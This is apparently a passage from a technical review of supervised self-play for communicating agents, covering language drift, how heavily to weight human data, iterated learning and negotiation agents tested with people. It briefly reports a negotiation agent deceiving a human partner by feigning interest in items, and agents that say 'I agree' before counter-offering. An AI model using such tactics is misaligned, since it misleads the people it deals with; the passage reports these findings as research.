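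Little of the gain depended on the messages' meaning. In one test, perplexity on Romanian was 265 without pretraining and 198 with it. When Yao and colleagues shuffled the words within each message, perplexity was 211, so about four fifths of the improvement remained. Sequences of nested brackets, which have no meaning, also helped, though usually less than the invented language.

### How invented languages compare with human ones

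Yao and colleagues also tried pretraining on human language, which is closer to the question of what should come first. They pretrained an image-captioning network on captions in either an invented language or English from one collection, then fine-tuned it on English captions from another. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Captions for fine-tuning | No pretraining | Invented captions first | English captions first |
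|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| 50,000 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Full set (about 500,000) | 35.8 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

English captions helped more than invented ones when data was scarce, but neither kind helped much with the full dataset. The invented captions need no human labelling, whereas the English ones came from a collection of more than 2.8 million. The researchers transferred only the image-processing part of the network, because transferring the caption-writing part too made the results worse. This is what one would expect if the network had to unlearn the invented words.

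With plain text, which language prepares a model better depends on the amount of data. At 2 million tokens, a corpus in an invented language was better preparation than one in Spanish. Enlarging the corpus to 30 million tokens lowered perplexity by a further 23.8 per cent for Spanish but only 2.4 per cent for the invented language, making Spanish the better preparation.

*XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turned this kind of comparison into a standard test. A language model trains on one language, has its word representations reset, and then trains on a small amount of text in each of ten human languages. The reset removes any invented meanings that would otherwise need correcting. Even so, all seven human languages tested prepared the model better than any invented one. Pretraining on the invented languages did beat no pretraining, but this advantage didn't always carry over to translation.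 In an English–French test with reduced fine-tuning data, five of the six invented languages gave worse results than no pretraining.

Better-designed games narrow the gap between invented and human languages. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) looked for game settings that produce useful pretraining data. A vocabulary of about 10,000 words worked much better than the few dozen that most such games use. Their best invented languages beat Hindi, which does unusually badly on this test, but were still much worse than the other human languages.

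Two papers extend the comparison beyond communication games. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) takes a small model trained by self-play and continues training it on natural text, images or sound. It learns faster than the same model starting from random parameters, so the baseline again has no pretraining. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests whether computation used on synthetic data before natural language would be better used on the natural language itself. With a fixed total budget, training on synthetic data first never gave better results, even when the model had to reuse the same 100 million tokens of natural text. It could help only as extra training on top of a small natural-language budget. The synthetic data did not come from communicating agents, so the result is only indirect evidence about invented languages.

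Language training has also come before communication in work on translation. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) took a large model already trained on text in many languages and fine-tuned it with a communication game. The fine-tuned model translated better than an unsupervised baseline in all four languages they studied. This shows that the language-first order can work with a large pretrained model, but the baseline was not the same model trained in the opposite order.

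## How often, how heavily and for how long should the human data be used?

After agents have learned from human examples, self-play training can drop those examples, return to them from time to time or include them in every update. It can also give them more or less weight relative to the reward. The experiments support keeping the data in use, but the right amount is less clear, partly because a weight that works in one set-up can be far too large or too small in another.

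### Dropping the captions after pretraining

In the picture game, Lowe and colleagues scored each schedule by how accurately the trained listener understood English descriptions of new pictures. Supervised learning followed by uninterrupted self-play did much worse than schedules that continued supervised training on the captions between periods of self-play. Those schedules differed little, whether the type of each update was random or alternated in blocks.

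Freezing the speaker helped slightly, and the listener also improved faster. The researchers suspect this is because a frozen speaker can't drift during a self-play block, so the listener keeps reading messages close to the English it has learned. They warn that the ranking may not hold in other domains.

With either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, the block schedule beat supervised learning alone on the same captions. Self-play updates, which do damage on their own, are therefore useful when continued training on human data corrects them.

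For each schedule, Lowe and colleagues kept the model with the best validation score. They therefore compared the schedules at their best, and we can learn little from the comparison about agents that keep training past that point.

### Why English gets worse before it gets better

Lowe and colleagues plotted the zigzag path of a block schedule on two axes, success in self-play and performance in English. Performance in English improved over time because the supervised blocks raised it by more than the self-play blocks lowered it.

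They interpret self-play as a regulariser, which is anything in training that steers a network towards some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Many listeners could fit the same 10,000 captions, and some would do badly on new pictures. Self-play favours the ones that can also use messages to find the right picture.

An example shows how a block can do harm at first and still help in the end. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe the agents, which agree with the human data whenever y = 0 and succeed at the game whenever y = x. Only the point x = y = 0, which represents English, satisfies both conditions. Each block moves the agents to the nearest point that satisfies its condition.

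| | x, y | Distance from fitting the human data | Distance from success in the game | Distance from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| After self-play | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| After supervised learning | 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| After self-play | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| After supervised learning | 0.25, 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Each self-play block worsens the fit to the human data and each supervised block restores it, but these swings halve in size each time. Agents that stop using the human data after pretraining end at the second row. They play the game perfectly, but nothing in the rest of their training moves them closer to English.

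This works only because one point satisfies both conditions. Without such a point, the swings would never die out. If English satisfies both conditions, training can drop the human data once the agents reach English, but if the conditions conflict, the reward will start pulling the agents away as soon as the data is gone.

Many different agents can satisfy both conditions. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs from different random starting points and found that they often disagreed about the same picture. A single student distilled from all 50 did significantly better than agents trained alone. Letting all 50 vote did better still, but it requires running 50 networks for each answer.

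### French, English, German

Lowe and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the ratio. Lee and colleagues' translation game provides better evidence on how heavily to weight human data. In this game, a speaker translates French into English and a listener translates that English into German.

The speaker and the listener first learn separately to translate, using transcripts of TED talks. They then play the game with captions from a collection of about 30,000 photographs, each described in all three languages. The English captions let researchers compare every message with a human translation, which they couldn't do in a game such as negotiation.

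The agents start with plenty to gain from practice. In the version by Lu and colleagues, the listener scored 20.12 BLEU in German when translating human English, but only 15.68 when translating the speaker's English, because the two agents' errors compounded. The captions are also a different kind of text from the talks.

Lu and colleagues tried several values of the supervised weight α. They computed the supervised loss, which held the speaker to English, on TED talks rather than on text about photographs. The table gives averages over five runs, each measured when its German was best. The last column shows how often a separately trained network, given the English message, picked the right photograph out of 20. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

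| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Photograph found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9 |
| Game, speaker frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9 |
| Game, no human data | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7 |
| Game, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6 |
| Game, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7 |
| Game, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the method has an inherent trade-off, in which a low α favours the task and a high α favours English. However, most of the loss on the task came above α = 1. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 improved the English score by more than ten points and lowered the German score by less than a tenth of a point. Raising it from 1 to 5 improved English by only 1.1 points and lowered German by 2.7. With α = 1, the agents kept nearly all the benefit of practice and all of their English.

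The paper's text gives the loss of English without human data as 10.2 points, but the results table implies 14.9. The smaller number matches the run with α = 0.1, so it may have come from the wrong row.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English messages. When people could see the French caption, they preferred the messages of a speaker trained with the supervised loss to those of the drifted speaker in 84 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred them to the messages of the speaker from before the game in 60 per cent, but that difference could easily be chance. When people judged the English alone, they preferred the pre-game speaker's messages in 69 per cent of comparisons. Playing the game may have made the messages more accurate and a little less fluent, but we could not tell that from the rise in English BLEU from 29.39 to 29.73. People still preferred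 the human captions to either speaker's messages by a wide margin.

### The same weight in another laboratory

Setting α = 1 is not a general recommendation. In *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues rebuilt the translation game and gave the supervised loss a weight of only 0.01. This greatly reduced drift but also lowered the task score. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a weight ten times as large had left English about ten points below its starting level.

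The two groups used different code and trained the speaker differently, with REINFORCE in the rebuilt game and the Gumbel estimator in the other. Either difference could change the size of the self-play gradient, and therefore the effect of a given α. The rebuilt agents also started with better translations and drifted much less without any human data. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that earlier papers overstated the severity of drift. If so, agents with good pretraining may need less protection from it, but choosing a sensible weight still requires measuring both task performance and language quality.

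How much human data is needed also depends on which agent people will use. Most studies of this game measure the speaker's English, but a flight-booking system, for example, mainly has to understand what people write. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the listener by giving it human English and scoring the German it produced. Its understanding hardly declined under any method, and training on reward alone even produced a better listener than keeping the speaker frozen did.

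This seems to contradict the picture game, where the listener understood English much less well after uninterrupted self-play. The difference may be due to the messages the listeners received. The rebuilt speaker stayed fairly close to English even without protection, so its listener was still training on something like English. That listener also had correct human German to learn from in every round. It might have forgotten more if the speaker had drifted further.

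### Taking the protection away

Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the supervised loss, gives some evidence about how long protection has to last. It alternates supervised updates with self-play, as the block schedule does, but after pretraining it takes its supervised examples from another agent rather than from people. In the translation game, each generation works as follows:

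1. Copy the current speaker and listener (the students) to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game for 4,000 updates.
3. Have the teacher speaker translate French captions into English, always choosing the most probable next word, and train the student speaker to imitate those messages for 200 updates.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on its messages for 300 updates.
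5. Begin the next generation from the students.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with little exposure to a language tends to pick up its regular patterns and miss its oddities. Here the student has 200 updates to copy what the teacher learned in 4,000. Lu and colleagues expected the student to learn the teacher's better translations more readily than the teacher's private conventions.

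Their measurements support this. In most generations, a language model trained on human captions assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. A small artificial game gave further support. Training students for too long in that game made their language worse when they imitated the teacher's complete word probabilities, which carry more information than single messages. With a short self-play phase, imitation kept interrupting the teachers' progress, while with a long one, the teachers drifted before the students copied them.

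In the translation game, the method reached 28.29 BLEU in German and 29.40 in English. Its German score was about one point higher than that of the supervised loss with α = 1, and its English score was roughly the same. However, Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce this success.

Lu and colleagues then stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary self-play. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply as soon as the procedure stopped, while the German score kept improving. Even after 60,000 steps, the agents had not reached a language that ordinary self-play would preserve, which in the earlier example would be a point that satisfied both conditions.

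The result also suggests that drift isn't caused only by agents still adjusting to each other early in training, because even those that had trained longest with a teacher to imitate drifted once the imitation stopped. This is indirect evidence about the supervised loss, since the test removed imitation of a teacher rather than human data. But the same reward would presumably cause drift if training dropped the human data instead.

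### Collapse after 150,000 steps

Keeping the human data may not be enough either. In their later paper, Lu and colleagues trained agents on the same game with the summed loss for 200,000 steps. The English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed, and this collapse was reproducible.

According to the paper's main text, raising α only delayed the collapse and lowered the task score. According to the more cautious caption of the accompanying plot, a larger α might remove the collapse, but also at the expense of the task. Either way, α becomes harder to choose, because a value that looks right early in training may be too small later.

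The length of training can explain the apparent conflict with the earlier paper, in which α = 1 stopped the drift. That paper's stopping tests came at 20,000 to 60,000 steps, well before the point of collapse. Its results table also reports each run at its best German score, so it would not show a later collapse of English. The supervised loss also stopped the drift in the rebuilt game, but Noukhovitch and colleagues ended those experiments at 40,000 steps.

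Adding the supervised loss also makes long runs slower. On the same type of hardware, 200,000 steps took 17 hours with self-play alone and 24 hours with the supervised loss added.

### Do the two losses pull in opposite directions?

To find out why English collapsed, Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the two losses were pushing the speaker. They used the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

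cos = g(sup) · g(self) / (|g(sup)| |g(self)|)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results, and |g| is the length of a gradient. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For most of training, the cosine stayed near zero, so a small self-play update made little difference to the supervised loss. Around the time the English score collapsed, the cosine began to fall below zero, meaning that the two losses partly conflicted.

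A negative cosine doesn't by itself mean that the supervised loss is getting worse, because the human data is still pushing back. For a small step of plain gradient descent on the summed loss, the supervised loss changes by about

−η [α |g(sup)|² + |g(sup)| |g(self)| cos]

where η is the learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the improvement from the human data, and the second is the effect of self-play. The supervised loss rises only if

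cos < −α |g(sup)| / |g(self)|

With α = 0.5 and gradients of equal length, the cosine would have to fall below −0.5. If the self-play gradient were ten times as long, a cosine below −0.05 would be enough. A larger α moves the threshold further from zero, which would help explain why raising α delays the collapse. The cosine alone isn't enough to tell whether training had crossed the threshold, because the threshold also depends on the lengths of the gradients.

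Lu and colleagues suspect that the conflict comes from the difference between the two sets of texts. The supervised loss trains the speaker on TED talks, while the game requires descriptions of photographs. Word frequencies differ between them, so a phrase such as "a man in a black jacket", which is common in captions, is rare in talks. A large network could learn to translate both kinds of text well, but in a small one, an update that makes the speaker better at one may make it worse at the other.

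Earlier results from Lee and colleagues support the idea that human text protects better when it resembles the task. When they added language-model likelihood to the reward, the scores depended on the language model's training text. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Text for the language model | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Wikipedia articles | 21.63 | 26.88 |
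| Captions (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | 24.85 | 27.60 |
| All three | 23.60 | 27.67 |

Captions preserved more English than Wikipedia articles did, and adding the articles to the captions didn't help. Holding the speaker to English also improved the German, so the pair got better at the task, as one would expect if each kind of training regularises the other. The results don't explain the late collapse, because Lee and colleagues stopped each run when its German score was best and used a bonus for probable sentences rather than a supervised loss on human translations.

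The timing of the cosine doesn't show that conflicting gradients caused the collapse either, because the collapse of English could have turned the cosine negative. If the speaker had drifted into a private code for some unrelated reason, the supervised loss would push it back towards English while the reward pushed it towards the code its listener now understood. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how conflicting gradients would trigger drift.

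The supervised loss also measures how well the speaker translates talks, whereas the collapse occurred in the English it wrote for French captions. A speaker might keep writing good English for talks while using a private code for captions, and the supervised loss would do little to correct this. Taking the supervised examples from French and English captions, with everything else unchanged, would test this explanation. If the collapse still occurred, the difference between talks and captions could not be the main cause.

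### Human data for the teacher only

Lu and colleagues' remedy, supervised seeded iterated learning, combines the two methods. The teachers train on the summed loss, which includes human data, and the student speaker then learns only by imitating the teacher, so it never has to follow two losses at once. With α = 0.5, these agents did about as well on the task as those trained by either method alone, had the highest English score and avoided the late collapse. The speaker assigned higher probabilities to human translations than under seeded iterated learning alone, but lower than with the plain supervised loss. The cosine did not turn negative, which fits the conflict explanation. But the method also introduces a new teacher in every generation and limits how much the student can copy, and either change might have prevented the collapse. A simpler alternative, adding human examples to the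 messages that the student imitates, was less reliable because the results depended heavily on the proportions.

### Starting from a handful of examples

Repeatedly using scarce human data can cause overfitting, in which agents learn the examples too closely and generalise badly to the rest. Lu and colleagues tried the supervised loss in a small object game with 3,125 possible objects, only ten of which were labelled. It improved both task performance and language at first, but the language score became unstable towards the end. They suggest that the agents had overfitted to the ten labelled examples.

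Even so, a few examples can help a lot if training keeps using them. Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, trained agents that could both speak and listen. Their main test used objects with three properties and an artificial language with 30 words, one for each value of each property. An oracle, a program that could already use the language correctly, took the place of a person.

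Each agent practised one role with the oracle on a few examples, going over them ten times. On the rest of the data it played against itself, taking both roles. In the basic condition, the only feedback was whether a round succeeded. In another condition, the agent also stored the oracle's messages and kept training on them with a supervised loss during self-play. The researchers also tested the supervised loss without self-play.

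The table shows accuracy on new objects for agents that spoke to the oracle but never listened to it. The listener chose among five objects, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Examples | Role tested | Self-play only (%) | Supervised loss only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Speaking | 24.5 | 44.9 | 34.1 |
| | Listening | 24.4 | 13.4 | 45.0 |
| 10 | Speaking | 23.9 | 62.7 | 41.7 |
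| | Listening | 25.7 | 18.5 | 51.1 |
| 50 | Speaking | 24.7 | 99.5 | 87.2 |
| | Listening | 22.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 |
| 200 | Speaking | 18.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| | Listening | 22.9 | 18.2 | 100.0 |

Without the supervised loss, agents trained by self-play performed little better than chance in both roles, even with 200 examples. The supervised loss alone taught them to speak but not to listen, because it trained only the part of the network that produces messages. Combining the two made the agents nearly perfect listeners with only 50 examples. Self-play had transferred what they knew as speakers to listening, which the oracle had never trained them to do.

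The table also shows that the transfer came with a loss of speaking accuracy. With 50 examples, adding self-play lowered accuracy from 99.5 to 87.2 per cent. With ten examples the loss was 21 points, and with 200 it almost disappeared. Self-play therefore moved the speaker away from the oracle's language even while the supervised loss was on, and did so most when there was little data to constrain it.

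Lovering and Pavlick say that their agents did well without the learning schedules that Lowe and colleagues had studied. Whether the agents had the supervised loss at all mattered much more in their experiments. They compared agents that had it throughout self-play with agents that never had it, so the agents may have been able to do without it once they knew the vocabulary.

Self-play did not always need the human data. When agents trained as speakers could play unlimited rounds with the oracle across the whole training set, they learned to listen with 100 per cent accuracy from success and failure alone. Here the reward carried information about the language, because the oracle already used that language and did not adapt to the agents' mistakes.

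## How do agents trained this way fare in dialogue with people?

Most experiments with supervised self-play test the agents with another network, but a few test them with people. In an early experiment, people had only a single word to interpret, while in later ones they bargained or asked questions over several turns.

### One word for a photograph

Lazaridou and colleagues combined their photograph game with an object-naming task. They used 100 labels and 100 symbols, so each symbol also stood for an English word. Both tasks used the same layer of the network, and they hoped the symbol for "dolphin" would keep its meaning in the game.

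Training the speaker on labels did not stop the agents from reaching full success in the game after 10,000 training rounds, half of them games and half labelling. The speaker used 88 symbols, compared with 38 for a similar speaker trained without labels. On 632 test pairs whose target belonged to a labelled category, it sent exactly the right label 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. The reward did not discourage it from sending other words.

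In the test with people, the agents played with objects cut out of photographs of natural scenes. Their 100 words seldom fitted these objects, and only 25 of the 298 pairs had a human description containing any of the words. Ten people judged each pair and picked the image that went better with the speaker's word. They chose the target 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't understand the word, they understood it about 36 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.68). Many of the successes relied on loose association. When the speaker sent "fence" for a patch of land, eight out of ten people chose the land.

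### Books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to negotiate in English. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) between them. Each player sees only what the items are worth to them. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player, but the values are set so that they can't both get all 10. The players exchange messages, and then each separately enters the deal they think they have made. Both score zero if the entries differ or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

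The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people on a crowdsourcing site, about 80 per cent of which ended in agreement. They trained a network on these dialogues to predict both players' words and the final division. Each agent uses this same network both to speak and to listen.

In the next stage, two copies of this network negotiated with each other, but only one learned. The other stayed fixed because updating both had led them away from human language. The learning agent used REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. Later words in a conversation got more of the credit, and a word 20 places before the last got about a third as much as the last one.

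With a fixed partner, the agents cannot develop a private code together, though the learner can still exploit any quirks the partner already has. The supervised updates also guarded against a private code.

### Four reward updates to one supervised update

Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on 16 human examples after every four reward updates. Counting updates alone, the supervised weight α is 1/4. But the learning rate for supervised updates was 0.5, five times the 0.1 used for reward updates, which raises α to 1.25.

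Gradient clipping also leads to this figure. The researchers shortened any gradient longer than 1.0, so, ignoring momentum, the supervised step could move the parameters by at most 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 per cycle. The four reward steps together could move them by at most 4 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.4, and only if all four pointed the same way. The human data could therefore move the network slightly further than the practice, despite having a quarter as many steps. These are upper limits, and the actual balance depends on how long the gradients were.

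Reward training lasted for 4,086 simulated conversations. If each conversation produced one update, the agent also made about 1,000 supervised updates, on about 16,000 examples. Each human dialogue provides two examples, one from each player's side, so those examples amount to roughly one and a half passes through the human data.

### Better deals, but fewer of them

Lewis and colleagues tested four systems on people. Two of them used rollouts, simulating how the conversation might continue before choosing each message. The table gives efficient deals, in which neither side could gain without the other losing, as a percentage of agreed deals.

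| System | Agent's score, agreed deals | Agent's score, all | Person's score, all | Agreement (%) | Efficient deals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5 | 66.2 |
| Reward-trained | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| Reward-trained, with rollouts | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2 | 82.4 |

When negotiating with people, the reward-trained agent outscored the supervised one only in negotiations that ended in a deal, averaging 6.4 points against 6.2. With failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 4.3 against 4.7. The paper's claim that reward-trained agents outperform supervised ones is therefore true only of completed deals. At 6.4 points a deal, the reward-trained agent would have needed agreement in about 73 per cent of negotiations to match the supervised agent's overall average, but it reached agreement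 in 67.3 per cent.

Reward training had the same effect with rollouts, raising the score on agreed deals from 7.1 to 8.0 but lowering the overall score from 5.2 to 4.6. The results table has no margins of error, and a gap as small as 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

The self-play results did not predict how the agent would fare with people. Against the fixed supervised partner, reward training raised the agent's overall score from 5.4 to 7.1, and the agreement rate rose slightly, from 87.9 to 89.9 per cent.

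### Misunderstood or turned down?

A negotiation can fail because the person doesn't understand the agent or doesn't like the offer. Lewis and colleagues attributed the failures largely to hard bargaining. The reward-trained agent with rollouts averaged 7.2 turns with people, compared with 5.3 for the supervised agent, and tended to rephrase the same demand each turn. The simulated partner often gave in to these repeated demands, but people often preferred to end the negotiation with nothing.

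People seemed able to follow the agents' English. The researchers had told them they were negotiating with another person, and few seemed to realize they weren't. Some of the bargaining also depended on people understanding the agent. In one dialogue, only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball, then offered to settle for the hats, and the person accepted, leaving the agent with 10 points and the person with 6. Lewis and colleagues call this deception, and it could only work on someone who believed the agent wanted what it first asked for.

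Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86 with reward training, so the typical probability the agent gave to each human word fell from about 18 to 17 per cent. Perplexity here measures how well the agent predicts what people write, and does not directly measure how ordinary its own messages are. The reward-trained agent did slightly better than the supervised one at ranking real human messages among 2,083 candidates. Neither result suggests much drift, and Lewis and colleagues point out that higher perplexity may reflect different bargaining choices instead of worse English.

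The agreement rate is harder to interpret, because a negotiation counts as failed both when a player walks away and when the two players think they have a deal but enter different terms. In a later experiment on the same task, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, found mismatched entries in nearly 30 per cent of cases, which they attributed to mistakes by the agent or the person and corrected by hand. Some of the nine-point drop in agreement that Lewis and colleagues saw may therefore be due to confusion about the terms.

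The reward-trained agent with rollouts had a habit of opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way often come at the end, and the other player rarely bargains further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned this pattern, so the words appeared to make its own offer more likely to succeed. Supervised updates do little to prevent this, because people often write "I agree" too.

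We also can't tell from this test how much the supervised updates contributed to the agents' English, because both reward-trained systems received them. Both had also trained with a fixed partner, which may have been enough by itself to preserve their English.

### The chatbots that "invented a language"

In the summer of 2017, news stories about research by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook claimed that chatbots had invented a language and frightened their makers into shutting them down. The two agents did drift into a kind of shorthand, according to Gizmodo Australia, when the researchers had them talk to each other without any incentive to keep to English. This was ordinary language drift, which the paper gives as the reason for keeping the partner agent fixed.

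The researchers ended those conversations because they wanted agents that could talk to people, not because they panicked, The Independent explained. Dhruv Batra, a co-author of the paper, objected in a statement carried by Netimperative that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "shutting down AI". The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) had reported in June, weeks before the alarming headlines, that the researchers had adjusted the model to deal with the drift.

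### Keeping the habits in the data

Human data teaches an agent how people bargain as well as how they write, and returning to it during self-play preserves both. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) examined bargaining separately in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*. Their agents divided the same books, hats and balls, but exchanged coded moves such as "propose", "insist" and "agree" instead of sentences. Coded moves can't become ungrammatical, so the experiment shows little about how supervised updates affect an agent's English, but it does test how they affect its strategy.

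The researchers deliberately started from poor data, keeping only dialogues in which fewer than half of the moves were distinct. These dialogues contained a lot of agreement and little haggling. Agents then trained on reward alone became aggressive and often failed to reach a deal, while those that interleaved reward training with supervised updates compromised too readily. In one negotiation, an interleaved agent accepted a proposal that gave the person every item, so the person scored 10 points and the agent scored none.

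Kwon and colleagues also varied the frequency of supervised updates, from one after every simulated negotiation to a single one after 4,085 of them. Against a simulated opponent, the results mostly fell between those of supervised learning alone and reward alone. With more human data, the agents reached agreement more often but scored lower themselves.

Interleaving was only a baseline here. In the method that the paper proposes, the learning agent trains on reward alone while its partner keeps improving:

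1. The learning agent negotiates with its partner and updates on the reward.
2. The partner picks out the negotiations containing the moves it found least probable.
3. An expert takes over the partner's side of those negotiations and finishes them.
4. The partner retrains on the original data plus the new examples.

In these experiments, a network trained on the full set of human dialogues served as the expert, in place of a person. The method alternates supervised and reward updates but applies them to different agents. In a variant closer to S2P, the learning agent also trained on the expert's examples and became more willing to compromise.

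The researchers then recruited 101 people, each of whom negotiated with every system. The proposed method beat interleaving on the agent's score relative to the person's, and beat reward alone on efficient deals. On average, all the agents, including the expert, scored lower than their human partners, so people bargained harder than one would expect even from the full dataset. Participants nevertheless rated the interleaved agent among the fairest and most effective, and among those they would most want to negotiate for them. These ratings may be partly because an agent that gives way easily is pleasant to negotiate against.

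### Explaining a passage to someone who hasn't read it

Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning as Conversation*, built an agent that reads a short passage and teaches its contents through conversation. They first trained a teacher and a student on human conversations about Wikipedia articles. They then froze the student and trained the teacher further through conversations with it about new passages from Wikipedia, news articles and research paper abstracts.

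The paper presents the training as a weighted sum:

L = γ L(reward) + (1 − γ) L(supervised)

The appendix, however, describes real interleaving. Each training step makes one reward update on a batch of simulated conversations and three supervised updates on batches of human ones, and these counts set γ. This corresponds to α = 3, the same ratio as in the random schedule that Lowe and colleagues used.

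The reward had two parts. One counted shared words to measure how much of the passage each message added to the conversation. The other came from a network trained to judge whether a reply followed from what came before. Neither part depended on whether the student had understood, so the agents had much less to gain from a private code than in a referential game.

Twenty-four people talked to the teachers without seeing the passages. They then read five sentences from each passage, each missing a key name or term, and judged whether they could fill the gap from the conversation. They also rated coherence and readability from 1 to 3.

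| Passages | Training after the supervised stage | Gaps filled (%) | Coherence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 30.0 | 2.07 | 2.79 |
| | Both rewards | 38.7 | 2.26 | 2.88 |
| | Coherence reward only | 33.1 | 2.42 | 2.81 |
| News | None | 28.1 | 2.28 | 2.67 |
| | Both rewards | 52.5 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| | Coherence reward only | 40.2 | 2.40 | 2.48 |
| Research papers | None | 30.5 | 1.58 | 2.55 |
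| | Both rewards | 51.8 | 2.16 | 2.53 |
| | Coherence reward only | 25.5 | 1.82 | 2.26 |

With both rewards, people learned more from the conversations and found them about as readable as before. Some of the gain in learning came from the teacher writing longer messages, nearly twice as long for news and papers, and copying sentences outright, which the reward for covering the passage encouraged. Copying helps because the test was made from the same sentences.

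The rows for the coherence reward tell us more about drift. These teachers were trained with the same three supervised updates per reward update, yet readability fell for news and research papers. One teacher said that "Concorde is famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04". Readability held up only for Wikipedia, where the human conversations covered the same kind of text as the passages. This fits what Lu and colleagues suspected about their translation game, that human data protects agents less when it comes from a different kind of text. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 16 passages of each kind, and two people's scores for the same teacher on the same passage had a correlation of just 0.16.

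Cai and colleagues also say that training on reward alone would lead to inarticulate and ungrammatical messages, but they didn't include a teacher trained that way in the test with people. The test only compared agents before and after the mixed training, so we can't tell from it how much of the readability came from the supervised updates.

### A partner that says no

Chawla and colleagues, also studying negotiation in English, traced agents' difficulty in negotiating with people to the simulated partner used in training. Because about 80 per cent of the human dialogues end in agreement, a network that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one example, it accepted a deal that gave it nothing and gave the reward-trained agent 8 points. An agent that practises with such a partner has no reason to learn to compromise.

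The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a "fair" reward, which subtracts three quarters of the gap between the two scores from the agent's own score. A deal that gives the agent 8 points and its partner 5 is then worth 8 − 0.75 × 3 = 5.75, less than a deal that gives both of them 7. The second was a tougher partner. They froze an agent that had already trained on reward and trained a new agent against it. If 20 messages passed without a deal, both scored zero.

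Each of the six agents below negotiated with about 100 people. The scores count walkaways as zero.

| Reward | Partner during training | Agent's score | Person's score | Walkaways (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Supervised | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8 |
| Own points | Trained on fair reward | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4 |
| Own points | Trained on own points | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7 |
| Fair | Supervised | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2 |
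| Fair | Trained on fair reward | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0 |
| Fair | Trained on own points | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2 |

The first row shows the standard method. Giving the agent a selfish partner, while keeping its own reward selfish, halved the walkaways and raised the person's score by about a point and a half. The agents' scores did not differ significantly.

It isn't clear whether these agents had supervised updates during self-play. Chawla and colleagues describe supervised learning followed by reward training and don't mention returning to the human data, but they built on the code and settings of Lewis and colleagues, who did interleave the two. If they left the supervised updates out, their easy-to-follow sample dialogues suggest that a fixed partner can be enough to keep short negotiations in English. Even two agents rewarded only for their own points stayed in plain English when negotiating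 with each other, though they repeated their demands until they ran out of turns.

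## What is gained by sampling from a language model and choosing by reward?

When supervised and self-play updates train the same network, the reward can damage the speaker's English, which training on human data then has to repair. In their 2020 paper, Lazaridou and colleagues instead used reward to train a separate network. They trained a captioning model on human captions and froze it, then used reward to train a small scoring network, the reranker, to choose which of the model's captions to send.

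### Twenty captions and a scorer

The game uses Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon pictures with about six human captions each. Each round has a single distractor, and in the difficult version it looks like the target. The captioning model sees only the target, so it may well mention a hat that appears in both pictures. Each round of reward training goes as follows:

1. The frozen captioning model samples 20 captions for the target.
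2. The reranker scores each caption, taking both pictures into account.
3. The speaker sends one of the captions according to the scores.
4. The listener picks a picture. A reward of 1 for the right picture or −1 for the wrong one trains the reranker by REINFORCE.

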